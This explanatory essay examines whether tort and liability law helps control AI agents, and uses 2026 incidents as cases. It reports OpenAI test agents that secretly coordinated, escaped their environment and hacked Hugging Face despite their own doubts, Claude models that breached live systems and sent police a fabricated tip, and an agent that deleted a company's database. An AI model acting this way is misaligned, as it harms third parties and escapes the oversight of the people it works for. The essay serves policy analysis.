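# Does AI liability law help control capable AI agents?

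## Liability law, AI agents and the incidents of 2026

AI liability law is the set of rules courts use to decide who pays, and occasionally who is punished, when an AI system does harm. Judges and legislators made most of these rules with careless drivers, faulty goods and employers in mind. Lawyers are now trying to apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions with little human direction. People who work on AI safety care about the result not only because it affects fairness to victims, but also because the right people may control their AI agents better if they have to pay for the harm. Scholars and politicians disagree about whether liability has this effect, and since July 2026 they have had a real case to debate.

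That month, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ran the test itself to measure how well its models could attack software. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage. Each model ran as many separate AI agents, which found ways to pass messages to one another that OpenAI had not intended.

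OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that it deliberately runs this kind of test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wants to know the most a model can do. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also reported that the company used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. That gap is harder to explain by the purpose of the test, because monitoring a model does not lower its score.

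OpenAI examined how much difference the missing safeguards would have made. It found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. It also estimated that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But that estimate is for the monitoring in place in August, after investigators had tuned some of the monitors with knowledge of the incident, so it is weaker evidence about what the company could have caught in July.

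OpenAI had warnings before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an AI agent using the improvised message board, and saw AI agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the AI agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the AI agents had been using, and rebuilt the service, after which the tests resumed. The people in charge of that response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the prototype had also escaped its test environment on other occasions, which OpenAI had not dated, without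 getting into another company's systems.

In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have", a small difference in wording that a lawyer for Hugging Face would notice.

The AI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Others suffered smaller intrusions, including a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI was also a victim, as its own AI agents read 956 secrets stored on its internal systems. None of this harm has an obvious monetary value. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI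 attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing, but that figure was for help building cyber defences and was not an estimate of losses.

Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion. The AI agents first ran code on its servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected them, shut them out and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It told the public on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the first code ran. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced the connection on 21 July. So the delay came mostly from OpenAI not seeing what was happening or, on 27 June, seeing part of it and judging that the test could continue.

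The AI agents' written reasoning, which is relevant to the later discussion of intent, includes remarks that the attack was probably outside their task. One agent noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", paused, and went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

By late August the attorney general of Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

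### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found that Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of incident from OpenAI's. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left them with a working internet connection, although the models had been instructed that there was none. The usual protections against hacking were off here too. In the worst case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

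The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic had found all three by 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on lawsuits, because victims will not sue over injuries they do not know about.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In a later, longer assessment, it withdrew its confident statements about what the models had believed and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It now described two faults in the models themselves. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic called the second fault "recklessness", which is also a legal term for consciously disregarding a serious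 risk, but the company was describing its models' tendency, not any employee's state of mind. The change of explanation could matter in a lawsuit, because a wrongly connected test environment looks like careless work by Anthropic, Irregular or both, while a model prone to disregard evidence looks more like a faulty product.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In this case, the organisation running the model was not the one that made it.

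In the other case, which did not involve hacking, a Claude model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, reported that the model was Haiku 4.5 and that it submitted the tip during an automated test. The test had the model interact with randomly chosen websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The police could perhaps sue over some wasted hours, but a false lead in a murder case could have done much more harm to anyone it implicated.

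### What liability law does

When a court awards damages, it moves a loss from the victim to whoever is responsible for it. The prospect of paying gives others in the same business a reason to take care, and the judgment puts on record whose fault the harm was. Compensation, deterrence and blame usually occur together, but they don't have to. An insurance payment could cover all of Hugging Face's losses without changing how OpenAI runs tests. Engineers often leave out blame on purpose, so that people will admit mistakes. Anthropic invoked this "blameless postmortem culture" when it wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. A judge deciding between Anthropic and Irregular would have to assign blame.

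Most of the law in question is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives an example. A start-up builds an AI sales agent, and a struggling company buys it and instructs it to be more aggressive. The agent then makes defamatory claims about competitors in a small fraction of its many thousands of conversations. Defamation is a tort, but the dispute is over whether the company that gave the instruction or the start-up that built the agent committed it.

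Lawyers call the party that puts an AI system to work the deployer and the party that trains the model the developer. In the example, the start-up may have built its product on a third company's model, which makes it even harder to decide who is liable. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face case, so a court could skip that question, usually the most troublesome one, and go straight to the standard OpenAI had to meet. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats that standard as a core disagreement: whether companies should pay for any harm their AI agents do, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. It also describes an everyday case of a kind courts may see more often. An Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

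Negligence, the more lenient of the two standards, makes a defendant liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. To win on this ground, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI did not, such as stopping the test on 27 June, and show that it would have prevented the break-in. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The textbook example is blasting with explosives. If a court treated testing hacking models the same way, it would hardly matter whether OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June.

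Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm that a defective product causes. It is clearly relevant to the AI sales agent, but much less clearly relevant to a research prototype that OpenAI never sold.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong, as when an employer is liable for a delivery driver who runs a red light on the job. It requires that the other party be able to commit a legal wrong. An AI agent cannot do so under current law because it is not a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Humans and companies are legal persons, which is why Hugging Face could sue OpenAI but not the model.

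### Three routes from liability to control

Controlling an AI agent means, roughly, being able to direct it, foresee and watch what it does, and stop it. Legal research of this kind could help with control in three different ways, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish.

Liability law's most familiar purpose is to give companies a reason to control their AI agents. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that people take more risks when they do not bear the consequences, so AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. It says present law does not achieve this, because a developer is liable only for neglecting a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have helped, and a young technology has few such precautions. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, wants a federal moratorium on state liability rules, partly because he believes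 judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply them consistently. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute, replies that Frazier underrates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability.

The Hugging Face case gives this idea limited support. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost, before any court had ordered it to pay damages. It already had a strong incentive to act, so it is hard to say how much a damages award would add. But several of the failures were ordinary organisational ones. The threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company foresee the unforeseeable, but it might well help with failures like these, for example by getting an observation made in May to the right people by July.

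A separate proposal uses the content of the law, rather than its penalties, as rules for the AI agent's own conduct. *Law-Following AI* argues that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for request them. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers whether these duties should be real or pretended. If they are pretended, courts could keep asking whether an act would have been illegal if a human had done it, but this gets harder to answer as AI agents do things no human could do, such as communicating in artificial languages.

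Anthropic's experiments bear on whether an AI agent with such duties would have left Hugging Face alone. Its researchers re-ran parts of Anthropic's own incidents with the evidence altered. When they added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Making it clearer that the targets were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt. A rule against breaking into other people's computers does little to restrain an agent that has wrongly convinced itself the computers aren't real. Getting AI agents to follow the law therefore depends on whether they judge the facts correctly, as well as on whether they know and respect the rules.

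The most speculative approach is to give AI agents a legal status of their own. An agent that could own property, make contracts and be sued would have something to lose by misbehaving and perhaps something to gain by cooperating. This works only if the agent cares about what a court can give or take away. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, and it is unclear whether any fine would have deterred them.

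### Lawsuits or new rules

The US government made liability the centre of its response to the incidents. On 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that nothing would do more for safety than making AI companies "liable for what they build and generate". He opposed an exemption from liability that he said the AI companies were asking for. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety while the industry worked towards voluntary standards, and that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. Bessent's complaint fits the Illinois bill much better than it fits Amodei's waiver.

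In a television interview the following week, he said more bluntly that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). President Trump had already written that the government has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, has a similar view. Both men think existing liability law works better than new rules, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Sacks objects to ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs. In remarks carried by Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the United States could lose that race if it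 created an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. He put the American lead at six to nine months.

Refusing the companies an exemption leaves the law as it is, so Bessent's argument works only if existing law would make them pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that it would. He warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

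A Senate subcommittee took up the question on 30 September, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that its members did not divide neatly by party. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, agreed with Bessent that the makers should be held responsible for their products, but thought Congress had to pass a law to ensure this, and he announced a bill. Two of his Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China. The Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough. At the White House the day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump described as "morally binding".

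The legal witness, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University, praised the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, as flexible enough to deal with new technology. He thought that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers could both work. This is close to the administration's view, but he also said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked for required evaluations, which lawsuits don't provide, while a company is still developing a model and using it internally. The Hugging Face intrusion happened at that stage.

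The White House has since moved a little in the same direction. On 9 October, after the news of the false police tip, its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and said that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Whatever its legal force, this warning goes beyond waiting for victims to sue. Victims can't sue over incidents they don't know about, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't know they had anything to sue over until Anthropic told them.

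## Control in law and in AI safety

Bessent was talking about AI companies' control over their own plans when he said they could slow down any time they wanted to. Whether a company can control an AI agent that is already running is a separate question, and lawyers and AI safety researchers tend to mean different things by "control".

Control can usefully be split into four abilities. People can direct an AI agent if it pursues the aims they give it and stays within the limits they set. They can foresee its conduct if they can roughly predict what it will do, including in situations nobody has tested. They can observe it if they find out what it is doing in time to act. They can stop it if they can halt it whether or not it cooperates, and preferably undo what it has done.

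A company can have some of these abilities without the others. In July OpenAI could stop its AI agents once it noticed them, but it did not notice them for eight days, and stopping them did not undo their theft of credentials.

Lawyers often care about the right to control. A worker usually counts as an employee if the company is entitled to tell them how to do the job, even if no manager ever does. A developer's right to control its own AI agent is nearly complete and goes further than an employer's right over an employee, because the developer may retrain, restrict or delete the model without anyone's consent.

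Safety researchers care about actual power over an AI agent, especially whether that power would hold up if the agent were working around it. Most machines escape their operators' control by breaking, but an AI agent can also do so because a restriction keeps it from finishing its task. OpenAI's AI agents did this when they left their test environment to look for the answers. If an AI agent hides its actions or interferes with a shutdown, its owner still has every legal right over it but loses the ability to use those rights.

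### A tiger, two cars and a deleted database

Under the old common-law rule for wild animals, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it escapes and mauls someone, however good the cage was. The rule matters most when the keeper has least control. Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, even if they cannot catch it. The keeper's choice to have a tiger justifies the rule, since nobody has to keep one and everyone who does knows it is dangerous. In the United States, strict liability generally covers only the dangers characteristic of the animal, so a visitor who tripped over a sleeping tiger would have to prove negligence.

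The keeper can therefore be liable with only very general foresight, even without being able to direct, observe or stop the animal at the time of the harm. A developer that tests its models' hacking with the filters off is in a similar position, because it knows what sort of harm to expect but not whose server will be damaged. The comparison works less well for the Claude model that sent Philadelphia police a made-up murder tip, because there is no settled list of the dangers characteristic of a language model.

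*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) looks at people who had much less choice than the keeper of a tiger, among them the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was supposed to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, but she appears to have been looking down just before the crash. The car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was unlikely to be at fault, and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

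Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish draws on decades of research showing that people pay less attention as automation increases, and that they are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency. Certification standards can make this worse. Elish describes standards under which an aircraft autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed under those standards.

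Elish writes about public blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability, although the two can influence each other. The operator does not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents came to light slowly, after investigators had spent months on the cause. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June could become a crumple zone, since they are easier to point to than whoever left the evaluations unmonitored. They had more control than the Uber driver, though, because they had seen an alert and could have stopped the test.

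Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer, rather than the person in the seat, pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. A car counts as driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The insurer pays anyone the car injures, including a passenger, and nobody has to prove that a human was careless or the software defective. If the victim was partly to blame, the court reduces the payment as though the car's behaviour had been the insurer's own fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer.

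The occupants keep a few responsibilities, each of which they are able to meet. The person in charge of the car can't claim for an accident caused wholly by their own negligence in letting the car start driving itself at the wrong time. A policy can also exclude cover for an insured person who makes prohibited changes to the software or fails to install an update they know is critical for safety.

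The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does something similar for criminal law. It protects a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it, from prosecution for the way the car drives. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that this immunity ends once the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so has run out. The Act therefore still allows the last-minute handover that worried Elish. HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for the full system, with the insurers' liability unchanged.

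This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI agents in general because it rests on compulsory motor insurance and on a government list of vehicles judged capable of driving themselves safely. It also covers only death, injury and property damage, which would leave out most of what Hugging Face lost.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had given its AI agent explicit safety rules, but nobody had listed the tasks the agent could safely do. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in late April the agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it. While looking through a file that had nothing to do with its task, it came across an access token for the cloud service where PocketOS kept its data. With that token it deleted the storage volume that held the live database.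 The deletion took about nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, and the cloud platform did not require anyone to confirm it.

PocketOS had the right to direct the AI agent, but the agent broke the rules. Nobody could have observed and stopped it in nine seconds. Useful control was available earlier, when someone left the token where the agent could find it and when someone chose where to keep the backups. A customer suing PocketOS would do better to base the claim on those decisions than on the agent's breach of the rules.

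### What each doctrine takes for granted

The legal doctrines differ in which abilities they presuppose, and in whom.

| Doctrine | Who is supposed to have control | What they are supposed to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer or deployer | Foresee the kind of harm, and direct, observe or stop the AI agent as well as a reasonable company would |
| Product liability | Maker or seller | Direct the product's behaviour through its design, and usually foresee how it could cause harm |
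| Strict liability | Whoever chose the dangerous activity | Foresee the general danger before starting |
| Vicarious liability | Employer or principal | Direct the work, as a matter of right |
| Criminal intent | The accused person or company | Direct the act, or foresee its result |
| Legal personhood | The AI agent itself | Direct its own conduct and foresee the penalty |
| Built-in legal duties | Developer, then the AI agent | Developer: direct the AI agent through training. AI agent: foresee when an act would be unlawful |

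Only negligence regularly depends on whether someone could observe the AI agent and stop it. Most of the other doctrines concern what people could do before the agent started, so a company might satisfy them and still have no way to intervene once it is running.

### Autonomy as an excuse

A company whose AI agent has caused harm may argue that the agent acted on its own. Defendants can escape liability when an independent cause breaks the causal chain between their carelessness and the injury, and the agent's action might look like such a cause.

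The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from claiming as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that another person or entity was also at fault. The ban took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

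No court had tested the excuse when California banned it. The legislature's own analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), notes that AI companies had defended themselves in other ways, such as by invoking free speech. The analysis gives the example of a company that skips recommended safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. Under the new law, the pedestrian wins by showing that the design or testing was faulty, even if the software acted autonomously.

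TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The objection seems wrong about the final text, which expressly preserves foreseeability. In the example, the pedestrian still has to show that the company was careless.

A better criticism is that the law may achieve too little. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the claim that an AI system acted unforeseeably, yet the statute lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability. A company that may not argue that its AI agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. For a highly autonomous agent, these arguments are nearly the same. OpenAI would have trouble arguing unpredictability in a California court, given what its staff saw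 in May, but a company with fewer warnings might succeed.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the excuse more broadly. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considers this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for AI agents. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that the system had done what it was told.

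Ferguson's factual claim is hard to accept as an account of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told its AI agents to do well in a hacking test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. In another case, the AI agent at PocketOS broke its written rules. But Ferguson's argument for holding companies responsible doesn't depend on the factual claim, since the owner of a lorry with bad brakes can be liable for a crash they didn't intend.

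Ferguson's remarks are not law either, as Brinsa points out, and his record suggests some limits. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson's reasoning protects a company from liability for its customers' misconduct, but it gives OpenAI little help because no customer was involved in the July test.

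Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies into keeping unalterable logs of who authorised each task and what permissions they gave. Logs would make AI agents easier to observe, but they can't help stop damage if no one reads them until afterwards.

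### Does responsibility imply control?

Even if someone is always legally responsible for an AI agent, they may not be able to control it. A British insurer pays for accidents caused by cars it doesn't control, and a keeper pays for the harm a tiger does after escaping. A statute can make someone responsible for an AI agent, but it can't give them a reliable way to stop it.

Liability does at least give people who have to pay for harm a reason to adopt any control that costs less than the harm. Some controls are easy to adopt. PocketOS could have moved a token, and OpenAI already had monitoring software that it wasn't using on its evaluations. But nobody yet sells a dependable way to predict what a new model will do when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle. A company facing liability for what the model does can pay for research, buy insurance, postpone the work, or decide that the profits are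 worth the risk and carry on.

Pretending that control exists is also dangerous. A company that wants to show someone was in charge can have an employee approve each of an AI agent's actions, even when the actions come too fast for anyone to review. Elish notes that designers often treat a "human in the loop" as assurance that human judgement will be available when needed. An employee who can't understand the actions or refuse them in time mainly gives the company someone to blame.

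### Requiring an off switch

Legislators can also directly require companies to have a particular ability. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the Department of Homeland Security to make rules obliging large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. If the department found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a shutdown. A company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

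Unlike a tort claim, a violation of these rules doesn't require an injury. A company without a working off switch would be breaking them even if its models had never harmed anyone. The House bill also comes closer than liability law to what safety researchers mean by control. Its list of serious incidents includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes, regardless of how much harm results, an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system.

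Even so, the bill would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could already stop its AI agents but didn't know that it needed to, and the bill contains no general duty to watch what a model is doing. The bill's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would start only when the company became aware of it. OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion two days after its alarm went off, so it would have met that deadline.

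The bill's definitions also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled, or no longer a test, once the AI agents were on another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't set this condition for "other structured testing". The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of AI agents escaping from a test.

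Under another generous provision, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which is a long time for an off switch not to work.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July (Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Two weeks later, in an interview posted on his website, Lieu said that the continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and could reconsider the exception for tests.

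## Reasonable care and foreseeable harm

Negligence law already fills part of the gap in the Kill Switch bill. No statute made OpenAI watch its hacking tests, but a company that carelessly fails to watch something dangerous may have to pay people who are injured as a result. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care by default to anyone whose person or property their activities foreseeably put at risk. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

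A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is a kind courts compensate. Each element involves a different assumption about what the developer could foresee.

### The four elements

A developer owes a duty of care only if it can foresee the kinds of people it might hurt, though it need not foresee their names or how the AI agent would reach them. A company that tests hacking with the filters off can easily foresee harm to anyone with a server on the internet. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Because examples like this were published two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI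 would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm.

The false murder tip is a harder case. Anthropic could probably foresee that a model acting freely on random websites would submit something untrue to somebody, but it's much less clear that it could foresee a fabricated witness statement reaching the police. The outcome may therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the harm.

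Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done with the knowledge the defendant had or should have had. Judges can assess this from the company's tests, its policies and its managers' decisions. They don't need to work out why a model behaved as it did, just as they don't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless. Breaking a safety law or ignoring a standard that most competitors follow counts heavily against the company.

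The plaintiff must then show that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness. If OpenAI's mistake was leaving its evaluations unmonitored, Hugging Face can use OpenAI's own estimate of how early monitoring would have raised an alarm as part of its evidence. A plaintiff who complains that a company skipped a test has a harder case, because nobody knows what the test would have found. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, thinks this difficulty will defeat many claims against AI developers.

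Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a crew member who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. By that reasoning, a jury could conclude that leaving a hacking test unmonitored caused a break-in that monitoring is meant to catch.

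Foreseeability matters again at this stage because a defendant is usually not liable for an unforeseeable kind of injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the concept is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they mean it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

The type of damage could be the biggest obstacle for Hugging Face, and foreseeability hardly helps. The general duty of care protects people against bodily injury and damage to property, but it covers emotional harm and purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market. Someone buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money. The trader owes them nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss.

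He also gives an example much closer to the July intrusion. An AI model repeatedly gets into a company's online database without damaging anything, and the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. He thinks tort law currently gives that company no remedy. Hugging Face could reply that it lost credentials and private code as well as staff time, but even if it proved that OpenAI was careless, it might recover little or nothing in negligence.

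### Putting a price on care

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Suppose a developer could isolate a hacking test more thoroughly for $2 million, and an escape would cause $300 million of damage. If the risk of escape is 1%, the expected loss is $3 million, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't pay for the isolation. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $300,000, so the developer can skip the isolation without being negligent. Skipping it becomes negligent once the risk exceeds about 0.67%.

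This assumes that the isolation would remove the risk. If it only cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it would save an expected $1.5 million and would no longer be worth $2 million. The right comparison is between the extra cost of a precaution and the extra harm it prevents. A footnote in Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer who faces a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe with $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes.

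| Programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive programme by a wide margin. The company in the example has only $5 billion in assets, too little to pay for the disaster, but a court applying the formula would still count the whole loss when deciding how much care the company should have taken.

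The arithmetic is easy once the probability is known, but no developer can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk when a new model is about to face an unfamiliar test. A court would have to work out what the company should have believed from what its staff had seen. OpenAI might have defended a low estimate of the escape risk before its staff saw the warning signs in late May, but hardly afterwards. By the time of the alert on 27 June, the precaution in question was only to pause the test, which would have been a small burden.

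Juries don't usually apply Hand's formula. California's standard instruction tells them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful for working out what a careful company should ask itself than for predicting the verdict.

### The case for negligence

Most scholars who have written about AI liability want to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations. He starts from the fact that today's leading AI systems rest on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be used for almost anything. Courts and legislatures designed the more specialised kinds of liability for particular activities and relationships, such as selling goods or employing people. A foundation model can do harm outside those settings, for example if it escapes from an internal test or is stolen.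 The general duty to take care applies in all of these situations.

He then points out that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model produces, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it will hold back some uses that do more good than harm. For example, a developer that must pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to hurt themselves will make the model refuse such questions too often. Its interests would be closer to the public's if it had to pay only when the decision to answer was unreasonable. Weil and others would use subsidies to correct this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the incentive to block a particular kind of answer, and that a government could hardly run one detailed enough to do so.

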